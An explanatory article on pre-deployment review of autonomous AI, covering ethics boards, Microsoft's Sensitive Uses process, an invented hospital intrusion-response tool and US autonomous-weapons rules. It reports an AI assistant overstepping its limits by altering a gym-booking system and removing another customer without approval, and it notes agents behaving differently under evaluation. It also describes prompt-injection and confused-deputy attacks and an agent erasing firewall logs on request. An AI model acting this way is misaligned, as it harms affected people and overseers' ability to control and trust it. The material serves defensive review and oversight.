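# How security, legal and ethics advisers review the limits on autonomous AI before deployment

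## What is reviewed, and how review boards are built

In a pre-deployment review of autonomous AI, reviewers examine a system before it is used to decide what it may do on its own and when a person must step in. Companies, armed forces and public agencies carry out these reviews, under various names and with very unequal powers. An autonomous system is one that, once started, chooses and takes some actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a software agent that reads a worker's email and books meetings, and a drone that flies its own patrol route.

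Much of a review concerns constraints, which are limits on what an autonomous system may do. They can apply to actions, targets, places, times, or the points at which a person has to approve. The simplest is an action list. For example, a company might let an agent read invoices and draft payments but give it no means of sending money. A geographic limit might keep a security drone inside the fence of the site it guards. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks in Microsoft's software, needs the user's explicit approval before any action that sends or modifies content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. The protection this rule gives therefore depends partly on how broadly users word their first request.

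Judging even this one rule takes several kinds of knowledge. A security engineer can test whether text hidden in an incoming email will trick the agent into following a stranger's instructions. A lawyer can judge whether the user had the right to let software handle the client data in that mailbox. Both could be satisfied with the rule and still miss that a clerk who approves two hundred requests a day has stopped reading them, or that the people a wrong message would hurt have no say in approving it. The review needs to cover those points too, and ethics advisers are the most likely to raise them.

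A review board is a standing group from several disciplines that examines a proposed system and its constraints before use. Its members usually work from documents such as impact assessments and legal reviews. An impact assessment describes whom the system could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. A legal review is a lawyer's written judgment on whether the system and its intended use are lawful. The power to approve or refuse deployment belongs to the decision-maker, a person or body that may or may not sit on the board.

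### Five design choices

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out five choices a company faces when it creates such a board: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. They wrote for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and they focused on harm to large groups of people, mostly leaving aside lawsuits and damaged reputations. They drew on existing boards and the literature on corporate governance but did not measure whether one design prevented more harm than another, so the benefits and drawbacks they list are untested arguments.

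A board can take on several responsibilities. It can advise the company's directors on the largest decisions, such as whether to take on a military partner, but it usually cannot make them listen. It can also oversee particular releases while the company can still stop a system, though this requires expertise and time that part-time members may lack. If the board helps with risk assessments, it adds a second check, but product teams may look less hard if they expect the board to catch what they miss. The board can also audit the company's risk management, which is most useful where no internal audit team exists. Interpreting the company's ethics principles has some effect if the principles are public and the interpretation is binding, but otherwise it may serve only as publicity. Finally, a board can act as a contact point for whistleblowers, a role that Schuett and colleagues call very promising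 but easy to get badly wrong.

A review board can be an external board, which is a separate legal entity tied to the company by contract, or an internal one made up of employees. An external board is more independent, can bind the company through the contract, and could in principle serve several companies at once. However, its members take longer to learn how the company works, and few companies are likely to want one because it would limit them. Employees on an internal board get information more easily and know the company's habits, but senior management can disband the board at will, and its members have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome.

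The rules on membership set who appoints and dismisses a board's members, how many there are, and how many hours they work. A company that picks every new member can steer the board over time, so Schuett and colleagues favour a board that chooses its own new members and whose members cannot be removed over the substance of a decision. Most of the boards they counted had between ten and twenty members. A larger board can review more cases and include a wider range of views, while a smaller one agrees sooner but is more affected by a single conflict of interest. Full-time members could study hard cases properly, but they are expensive and hard to find, and none of the external boards in the paper seemed to require full-time work.

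The first appointments to a board matter especially, as Google found in 2019. The company announced an outside council on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) and ended it on 4 April. Time reported that, in between, one of the eight people invited had declined and Google staff had petitioned against another.

Decision rules can determine the outcome of a review. On a board of ten, a proposal needs six votes if the rule requires a majority of all members, but only four if it requires a majority of those present and seven attend. If the threshold or the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) is too high, the board tends not to act. If only the company can call a meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency that the company would prefer to handle alone.

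The last choice concerns money, information and outside help. Direct funding from the company is simple to arrange but gives the company influence over the board. Meta instead funds the Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust that it pays into several years in advance. Information from management is convenient but may be slanted, late, or buried in long documents, while board members need more time to gather their own. Whistleblowers' accounts may instead be too negative, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check several sources. Outside auditors bring a fresh view, but a company open to an audit could commission one itself, in which case the board pays for a duplicate.

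### Advice, approval and waiver

Whether a board's conclusions are binding matters more than most of these details. The decision-maker may lawfully ignore the result of an advisory review, but if the review is binding, deployment requires the board's approval. Schuett and colleagues expect binding boards to be more effective and credible, but also expect companies to resist them. In 2023, they knew of only one AI ethics board with binding powers, Meta's, whose powers covered content moderation, not the release of AI systems. Advisory boards are more common. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, makes recommendations to the company's executives, who make the final decision.

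Binding and advisory boards differ less than their definitions suggest. A company that breaks its contract with a binding board faces, at worst, a claim for breach of contract, and the contract may let the directors override the board, for instance by a majority as large as the board's own. An advisory board can exert some pressure by publishing its advice, and its members can resign, as nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, a police supplier, did in 2022 over a plan for armed drones. Employees or shareholders may also take the board's side. Most of this pressure depends on outsiders hearing of the dispute, so it is weak when the system under review is secret.

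A waiver is a formal decision to skip a review or a constraint in a particular case. An override leaves a record of the board's assessment, but when an official waives the review itself, there may be no assessment to consult afterwards. It therefore matters who may grant a waiver, whether they must give written reasons, and when the waiver expires.

### How Microsoft sorts its cases

A large company produces far more AI features than any board could examine, so someone has to sort them by risk first. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review is one of the better documented examples, though nearly all of the documentation comes from Microsoft. *Aether Committee*, a page on Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz's website, traces the review to 2017, when a working group of Aether, the company's internal AI ethics committee, proposed criteria for selecting projects for special review before deployment. The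 Office of Responsible AI, a central team that Aether helped to form in 2019, later took over the programme.

The criteria have changed little since. A case goes to review if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict someone's human rights. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft separates these sensitive uses from restricted uses, on which the Office of Responsible AI places specific limits, and from unsupported uses, for which the system was not designed or evaluated. Microsoft's rules for AI applications bought from other companies prohibit any deployment in a restricted category, without deliberation.

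Microsoft expects every employee to report sensitive uses. Its training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how one case moved through the older review route, which ran through Aether. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee entered the three uses in a central submission tool, which sent them to a Responsible AI Champ, a local employee who links product and sales teams to the central office. The Champ gathered facts with the Office of Responsible AI, looked for guidance from similar past cases, and then took all three uses to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group. The full Aether committee sat above the working group and advised senior leadership, who decided novel cases with high impact.

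The working group decided each use separately. It refused to support the traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the environment around it was mature enough to contain the harm from a wrong match, and the customer dropped the idea. It allowed a proof of concept for the uses inside the prison, with human control over the system, staff training, and a feedback channel between customer and supplier. Microsoft says that in other cases reviewers have told project teams not to proceed.

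Company rules require product teams to follow the review's requirements. For senior leadership, the review is advice, and no outside body has a contract that would oblige the company to follow the result. Schuett and colleagues regard this as almost unavoidable for an internal board.

A dedicated team now handles the cases. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists members with backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, product management, public policy, international relations, user research, data science, social science and law, and a wider panel adds specialists in human rights and privacy. Reviews often lead to requirements stricter than the company's baseline. One review covered Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary of a radiology report. In line with the team's requirements, a radiologist must review and sign off each draft before it can enter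 a patient's record. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. Microsoft presents this figure as a sign of quality, which it may be, but the figure could also result from some radiologists signing without reading closely.

Autonomy has become a common reason for referral. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, roughly a quarter of the 1,900 or more it has processed since 2019. Microsoft classes over 30% of the cases from that year as involving agents, software that operates a computer, or autonomy in office work. Copilot Cowork went through the review, and its developers' safeguards included its approval rule.

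Alongside the Sensitive Uses review, Microsoft runs a broader check on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. This check covered nearly 2,500 cases over the same twelve months, compared with the more than 1,300 that Microsoft counted for 2024. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software assigns each case the requirements for its level of risk. This saves experts' time, but the sorting is only as good as the answers, which come from people who want to release a product. Microsoft has added quality checks to this step but has not given an error rate for it. Its case statistics break the 450 cases down by technology and customer sector, but do not include how many the reviewers refused or cut back.

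### Scope and re-review

An approval's scope is limited to the uses, targets and conditions the reviewers examined. In the prison case, the approval covered only a proof of concept inside the facility, and the customer had to come back before deploying the system more widely. Wider deployment was a re-review trigger, which is a change in the system or its use that makes an earlier approval lapse.

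General rules can also set triggers for review. In the second version of its internal Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) told teams to update and review a system's impact assessment at least once a year, whenever they added a new intended use, and before each new stage of release. Those triggers suit a product whose abilities stay the same between releases, but an agent can also change when its developers connect it to a new tool or replace the underlying model. On a literal reading, neither change would have reopened the assessment if the intended use and release stage stayed the same. Teams did submit some such changes for review, since Microsoft noted a rise during 2024 in generative AI cases that involved an upgraded model. The company has since rebuilt the Standard, adding requirements specific to agents, and now describes its reviews as moving from one-off assessment at release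 to continuous governance.

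## What each discipline contributes: one security tool put through review

Suppose a hospital in the European Union wants to buy a tool that stops intruders on its network. The example and its figures are invented. The tool reads security alerts from 5,000 computers, uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to judge whether an intruder controls one of them, and disconnects that computer without waiting for a person's approval. The hospital wants the tool because it acts quickly. An intruder who gets into an office computer at night may reach the patient records before anyone has read the first alert. A security engineer, a lawyer and an ethics adviser sit on the review board, which advises the hospital's director, who makes the decision.

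### The arithmetic of wrong disconnections

In a typical month, intruders compromise 10 of the 5,000 machines, and the tool catches 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.2% of the 4,990 clean machines, or about 10. The tool therefore disconnects about 19 machines a month, of which about 10, or 53%, are clean.

More than half of the tool's disconnections are mistakes, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise that it leaves 99.8% of clean machines alone. This is because clean machines outnumber compromised ones by 499 to 1. The share of mistakes rises as intrusions become rarer. With only two compromised machines in a month, about 85% of the disconnections would be mistakes, and in a month without intruders all of them would be. Halving the false-flag rate to 0.1% would cut the share of mistakes to about 5 in 14, a bigger improvement than catching the tenth intruder would bring.

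These rates are uncertain. If the tool catches 9 of 10 intrusions in a month's trial, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Six months of the same performance, 54 out of 60, would narrow the interval to roughly 80–96%. The true rate may also be lower than any trial suggests, because the hospital can count a missed intrusion only if someone finds it by other means.

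### Security: what the tool can touch, and who else could use it

The security engineer begins with what the tool has permission to do on the network. It needs to read alerts and switch off connections. It doesn't need to open patient records, delete files or change its own permissions, so the engineer wants the supplier to remove those powers. Security specialists call this least privilege. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes strict adherence to it as critical for AI agents. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced the guidance on 1 May. Earlier advice was often narrower. For example, a May 2025 paper from the US National Security Agency concerned the data used to train and operate AI systems.

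The agencies illustrate the danger with a purchasing agent that has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. In this pattern, known as a confused deputy, someone with few powers manipulates a system that has many. In the hospital, the weak point could be the software that passes alerts to the tool. The engineer therefore asks the supplier to check the tool's permission at every disconnection, because a tool checked only at start-up could still act after circumstances had changed.

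An attacker who knows how the tool reacts could also make hundreds of healthy machines send suspicious traffic, and the tool would then shut down the hospital's own network. Because the tool contains a language model, the attacker could also hide instructions for it in a file name (prompt injection). Filters catch some of these attempts. A cap on disconnections is cruder but does not depend on recognising the trick. The engineer proposes that the tool must stop and call a person after five disconnections in an hour. At 19 disconnections a month, five in an hour would be very unusual. However, a real attack that spread quickly would also hit the cap, and someone would have to be awake to lift it.

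A technician can reconnect a machine in a minute, but the effects of the disconnection may be harder to undo if a doctor was looking up a patient's allergies at the time. The agencies recommend sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and this sorting has to cover consequences outside the network. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small example from Australia in August 2026, when an AI assistant altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not put the customer back.

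The engineer wants the tool to run for three months in shadow mode, in which it records what it would have disconnected but disconnects nothing. Meanwhile, a separate team would stage attacks on a copy of the network. The agencies recommend such isolated testing, followed by a release in stages, but they also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and that current test methods only partly reproduce real conditions. Good results in shadow mode would therefore justify little more than a limited first release.

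Logs need protection for the same reason. If the tool can edit the record of its own actions, an intruder who controls the tool can erase the evidence. The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, and a person to approve any request to delete them. In one of their scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

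In the engineer's design, the tool's off switch only prevents new disconnections, and staff then reconnect machines one at a time. If switching the tool off reconnected every machine, an intruder who reached the switch could reconnect all the compromised ones at once. Staff must also be able to reach the switch when the network is down, so it can't be a button on a web page inside that network.

The agencies recommend using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This counts against the whole proposal, because cutting off a computer in an operating theatre is both high-risk and sensitive. In a statement on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging, saying it expects agents to become a powerful aid to cyber defenders. It still advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and to widen an agent's autonomy only as their confidence in it grows.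 This suggests that the hospital should start with office computers.

### Legal: authority, data and liability

Armed forces have a specialised form of legal review for new weapons, but the hospital's lawyer has to draw on several areas of law. The first problem is that the hospital does not own all the machines. The manufacturer leases the scanners to the hospital, a university owns the computers in a shared laboratory, and some doctors connect their own laptops. The hospital may have no right to interfere with these machines, and in some countries doing so without permission could be a criminal offence. A maintenance contract might also require a machine to stay constantly connected for the manufacturer to support it. The lawyer asks for a list of machines that the hospital owns or has written permission to disconnect, and wants the tool to leave all others alone.

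To spot an intruder who has stolen a nurse's password, the tool needs a record of when she normally logs in, from where, and which systems she opens. Keeping that record amounts to monitoring staff, whatever the hospital's purpose. Employment law may require the hospital to inform employees first, and in countries such as Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor them.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Disconnecting a clerk's computer for half an hour probably doesn't meet that threshold, but automatically suspending her because the tool had flagged her account three times would come much closer. Where the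 exceptions for contracts or explicit consent apply, the person can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. The lawyer's simplest solution is to keep the tool's output out of personnel decisions.

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The tool would systematically monitor employees on a network that carries health data, so a cautious lawyer would assume the duty applies. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them. The hospital must take advice from its data protection officer and, where appropriate, ask the people affected or their representatives for their views. If the risk remains high despite the measures, the hospital must consult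 the regulator before the processing starts.

The EU AI Act probably adds few duties for now. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components of certain critical infrastructure. Hospital networks are not on that list, and the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. The tool could become high-risk if the hospital also used it to evaluate how employees behave, because the Act's employment category covers such systems. Even then, the hospital would have time to prepare. The National Law Review (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

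According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission's new guidelines on what counts as high-risk are still a draft, so the lawyer will need to check the tool's classification under the Act again. If the tool came with a chat assistant that answered questions from staff, its provider would also have to make clear that they were dealing with AI. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the transparency duty for systems that interact directly with people among those the amendment did not defer, in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

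If a patient is harmed because a ward could not open her record, she will most likely claim against the hospital under national law. Whether the hospital can recover the money from the supplier depends largely on their contract, and software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to a sum far below the cost of a serious injury. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, may also give the patient a direct claim against the manufacturer if the tool was defective. The cyber agencies advise organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk before they deploy an agent. For the hospital, this means naming a manager who answers for the tool's mistakes.

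Duties to notify also depend on the share of false alarms. Under the GDPR, the hospital has 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. When more than half of the disconnections are false alarms, a disconnection alone is hardly enough to make the hospital aware of a breach. But it does give the hospital reason to investigate, and leaving a Friday night alert until Monday would be hard to defend. A mistaken disconnection can itself be a breach, because European regulators also count loss of access to personal data as one. The EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services require an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. The lawyer therefore asks for every disconnection to alert a named person who can start these procedures at any hour.

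### Ethics: who bears the errors

Even if the tool is secure and lawful, its mistakes could be badly distributed, so the ethics adviser asks which machines the ten wrong disconnections would affect. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 machines are in intensive care, operating theatres and the emergency department. If errors were spread evenly, these machines would have 0.8 wrong disconnections a month, or nearly ten a year. But clinical machines often run old or unusual software, which the tool could flag as suspicious. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would account for four of the month's ten errors while making up only 8% of the machines. The overall false-flag rate would still be 0.2%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would miss the imbalance.

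The adviser also asks whether the response is proportionate. Full disconnection is the most drastic step available, and the tool could instead block a machine's internet access, or stop it from contacting other computers while leaving its link to patient records open. The difference hardly matters for an office computer, but on a ward it may determine whether treatment can continue.

If the tool cuts off a nurse's computer, she needs a way to contest the decision within minutes, which a complaints form can't give her. The patient cannot contest it at all and will probably never learn why the treatment was late. Neither helped to design the tool. The adviser notices that the proposal came from the IT department, that the board meets during office hours, and that no night nurse, patient representative or medical equipment technician has seen the proposal. The technician may be the only person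 who knows which machines stop working properly without a connection.

Computer security has its own ethical guidance in *The Menlo Report* (Kenneally and Dittrich, 2012), which adapts the principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 US guide to medical and behavioural research, to research on information and communication technology. The Belmont principles are respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. In the hospital, respect for persons would mean telling staff about the monitoring and considering people who never use the tool but depend on its decisions. Beneficence would require the board to weigh the intrusions stopped against the treatment interrupted, and justice would rule out protecting the accounts department in ways that harm the emergency department. *The Menlo Report* also adds respect for law and public interest, which includes being open about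 one's actions and accountable for them.

The report was written for researchers, and hospitals are not required to follow it. When the US Department of Homeland Security sought comments on it, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that such principles are non-binding, unenforceable and give individuals few rights. The group urged the department to abide by federal privacy law instead, according to a copy of its statement on PogoWasRight, a privacy news site. The objection is fair where a statute already covers the problem, as the GDPR does for staff data, but no statute sets how many interrupted treatments the board may accept for each intrusion stopped.

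Some evidence suggests that ethics reviewers notice things that project teams miss, though it comes from research funding. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply to a Stanford institute for AI funding must attach a statement of the risks their project poses to society and explain how its design will reduce them. The institute picks the proposals it would like to fund, and a panel drawn from fields such as anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy then reviews them. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from its own broad field and one from another. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the whole panel discusses the most worrying cases. The institute releases no money until the review is complete, but the panel only advises, and the institute makes the final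 decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the teams behind all 6 large proposals and 10 of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Researchers wrote most often about whether their data and participants were representative, while panellists most often added the risk of harm to particular groups of people. The hospital's ethics adviser does something similar by breaking down an average error rate by ward.

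The review's effect on the projects is less certain. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the process had influenced their design. All said they would go through it again, although 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if required. The survey relied on researchers' own accounts and did not measure their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied partly because the programme included an ethics review. Of sixteen researchers interviewed, only four could name a specific change. Another six were at too early a stage to do so but expected some influence. One researcher had already collected the data that worried the panel and could no longer change anything. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it held the review after signing the contract.

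Bernstein and colleagues also acknowledge that their panel did not yet include people from the communities that the research might affect, a gap it shared with the hospital's board. By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, according to a submission by people who run or work on it (Stanford HAI, 2024). The submission describes how the panel might handle a decision aid for clinicians whose developers promise to support doctors' judgment without replacing it. Panellists could reply that the promise is not enough and ask how the design puts it into practice. The hospital's proposal contains a similar promise, that "staff remain in control", and the adviser asks which button staff would press.

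### Speed against human approval

The ethics adviser wants a person to approve every disconnection, but the security engineer objects that this defeats the purpose of the tool. An on-call engineer would have time to review each of the 19 requests a month properly. If she took 20 minutes to respond at night, rejected eight of the ten wrong disconnections and mistakenly rejected one of the nine right ones, the hospital would disconnect ten machines a month, two of them healthy. The share of mistakes would fall from 53% to 20%, but one more intruder would stay on the network and the other eight would each have an extra 20 minutes before being cut off.

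In current practice, most companies seem to side with the ethics adviser. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells such tools, 70% of security professionals said that AI could act in their security operations centre only with human approval. Another 13% let it only recommend actions, and 14% let it take some actions alone. Among chief information security officers, 18% reported independent action, compared with 9% of the analysts who handle threats. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how advanced their systems are, though the two groups may also work for different kinds of companies.

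A survey of 450 security leaders by Torq, which sells security automation, gives a different impression. *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026) found that 72% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI for incidents of medium severity or below. Torq's *AI SOC Report Digital Infographic 2026* (2026) adds that only 3% wanted human approval for everything. More than nine in ten were confident in AI for containment, which is the hospital tool's job, but only 37% used it for that. The two surveys are compatible if security teams would accept more autonomy than they currently allow. Both sponsors profit when companies buy more automation, so they can also use the gap between confidence and use to sell their products.

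These figures show how much freedom the tools have, but not who granted it or how it was reviewed. The limited evidence on rules suggests that many teams have few. HostingAdvice's *Cyware Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of just over 100 security professionals at an industry conference wanted AI tools with human oversight, but only 32% had clear rules for using them. Cyware, which sponsored the survey, sells security software. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a software company's page about research by the training organisation SANS, reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

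The hospital's board settles the dispute by dividing up the machines. The tool may immediately disconnect any of the 4,600 non-clinical machines, and a person checks each case within 30 minutes. On the 400 clinical machines, the tool may immediately block every connection except the one to patient records, but full disconnection needs approval from both the on-call engineer and the nurse in charge. If alerts fell evenly across the hospital, those two would receive only one or two requests a month. Until the engineer and nurse answer, an intruder on a ward computer keeps a path to the patient records, and the director has to accept that risk explicitly.

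The hospital, not the tool, keeps the list of clinical machines. This follows the cyber agencies' advice that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Someone has to update the list whenever a computer moves from an office to a ward, or that computer will not be protected in its new location.

### Full logs against keeping little data

The engineer wants to record everything the tool reads and does, and to keep the record for a year, because intruders sometimes stay hidden for months. The cyber agencies also advise broad monitoring, covering an agent's prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and decisions as well as its final outputs. The lawyer replies that such a record would show when each nurse logged in, how long she was away from her desk and which patient's file she had open. The GDPR requires the hospital to collect no more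 personal data than it needs for its purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A year of complete logs would also be a valuable target for intruders.

Both agree that the hospital must be able to reconstruct a disputed disconnection, which requires far less than all the data. The board therefore separates two kinds of record. For twelve months, the hospital keeps a record of each disconnection: the machine, the time, the evidence behind the decision and the name of anyone who approved or reversed it. It deletes the raw activity logs after 30 days unless an investigation is open. In the raw logs, codes replace employees' names, and the data protection officer holds the key. Managers may not use either kind of record to assess staff.

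If the engineer discovers in June that an intruder arrived in February, the raw logs from February will be gone, because they are kept for only 30 days. That period may also become too short legally. If the tool ever became high-risk under the AI Act, the hospital would have to keep the tool's automatically generated logs for at least six months, so the lawyer adds a change to high-risk status to the re-review triggers.

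### The agreed constraints

The board recommends a three-month trial in shadow mode and then a first release under the following constraints.

| Constraint | Who asked for it |
|---|---|
| The tool can read alerts and restrict network connections, but cannot open patient records, alter logs or change its own permissions. | Security |
| After five disconnections in an hour, it stops and calls a person. | Security |
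| Staff can halt new disconnections from a switch that works when the network is down. | Security |
| It acts only on machines that the hospital owns or has written permission to disconnect. | Legal |
| Every disconnection alerts a named person who can start the notification procedures. | Legal |
| Raw logs last 30 days and disconnection records twelve months; neither may be used to assess staff. | Legal, with the twelve-month record added for security |
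| Full disconnection of a clinical machine needs approval from the on-call engineer and the nurse in charge. | Ethics |
| Any ward can call a staffed number to get a wrongly disconnected machine back. | Ethics |
| The hospital counts errors by ward each month and shows the results to nurses and patient representatives. | Ethics |
| Approval lapses after six months, or earlier if the supplier replaces the model, the hospital adds a new use, or the tool's legal classification changes. | Security and legal |

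## US autonomous weapons: approval by senior officials, twice

For some autonomous weapons, the US military needs the approval of three senior officials before full development begins and again before troops receive the weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets these rules. (The Trump administration now calls the department the Department of War.) Unlike the hospital board, which advised the one director who decided, this review is binding, and a weapon that fails it can go ahead only with a waiver.

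The directive requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. It does not ban any type of weapon outright or require a person to approve each attack. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision. The directive also does not define "appropriate levels". US diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

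### Which weapons need senior review

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and interrupt but that would otherwise continue on their own. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, although it may track them, control when it fires and steer itself to them.

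Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over an area and destroys rocket launchers. If an operator picks out a launcher on a screen and the drone then chases it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to attack any rocket launcher it finds, it is autonomous, because under the directive a general class of targets does not count as a specific group.

The boundary is less clear when the target is a group. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, a permissible target for a semi-autonomous weapon. Twenty minutes after reconnaissance aircraft spotted the formation, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks. If it may, the drones are choosing targets in a situation the brigade never considered, even though nobody had to submit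 them for senior review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review if the military doesn't intend them to work autonomously in any mode. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, as long as they attack equipment and not people. These include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships, vehicles and aircraft with people on board, against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers. They also include operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which would include many jammers.

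Whether a weapon is exempt can therefore depend as much on the orders for using it as on how it is built. Anduril, a US defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security reports, based on a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The drone would count as semi-autonomous when used this way, but a change in its operating procedure could make it autonomous without any change to the aircraft. The directive forbids combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations around the world, from making such a change to an exempt weapon or its use without specific approval.

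The military services submit their own weapons for review, so they make the first judgment about which ones need it. Department guidance must require them to document any exemption before development and again before fielding. They can ask an internal working group for advice, but the directive does not require it. Microsoft's sorting of AI products has a similar weakness, because the level of scrutiny depends on answers from people who want to release the product.

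The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a software agent that chose which enemy server to attack, though it would cover a drone that chose which truck to attack. It provides no substitute for the senior review of these cyber capabilities. Other military rules fill part of the gap. The US Air Force, for instance, has required its lawyers to review cyber capabilities as well as weapons, but this is a legal check by one service rather than a joint decision by officials responsible for policy, engineering and operations.

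### The two approvals

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the approval before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whose office buys and maintains weapons, joins them for the one before fielding.

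In the largest programmes, formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B. In others, it starts after a preliminary design review, once engineers have reduced the main technical risks. The Army could therefore have spent years on research and early designs for its rocket-launcher drone before any of these officials had to approve it. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, rather than for tests or exercises. The definition includes prototypes, so the Army could not avoid the second review by calling its drones experimental when it sent them to a war.

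The directive sets out what the officials must verify each time.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, its training and its doctrine allow this in practice. |
| Time and place | The design keeps each attack within the period and area the commander intends; otherwise the weapon stops or asks an operator. | No separate item |
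| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of the risks to them. | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design addresses failures, tampering and cyber attacks. | The protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use. |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action. | Tests assess the weapon under those conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly. |
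| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, the controls are easy to understand, and there are clear procedures for switching functions on and off. |
| Ethics | Plans exist to keep any AI consistent with the department's principles. | The use of any AI will be consistent with them. |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete. | A legal review is complete. |

The drone's commander might let it search a square ten kilometres on each side for forty minutes. Before development, the officials would check that the design includes a way to end the search when the time runs out or the drone leaves the square. Before fielding, they would look for evidence that the drone works when an enemy jams its signals or puts out decoys, and that its operators know how to shut it down.

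The second list has no separate item on time and place, or on risks to people and objects that are not targets. The drone would still have to respect its limits, because the directive's general policy requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons do so. But officials have to confirm these two points separately only while the weapon is still a design.

As in the hospital example, holding the first review early helps because a plan is easier to change than a finished purchase. By the time a weapon is ready for fielding, the department has paid for it, and its supporters can cite that spending in its favor. Refusing the weapon at that stage would be expensive, but the decision would rest on better evidence because officials could read test results instead of test plans.

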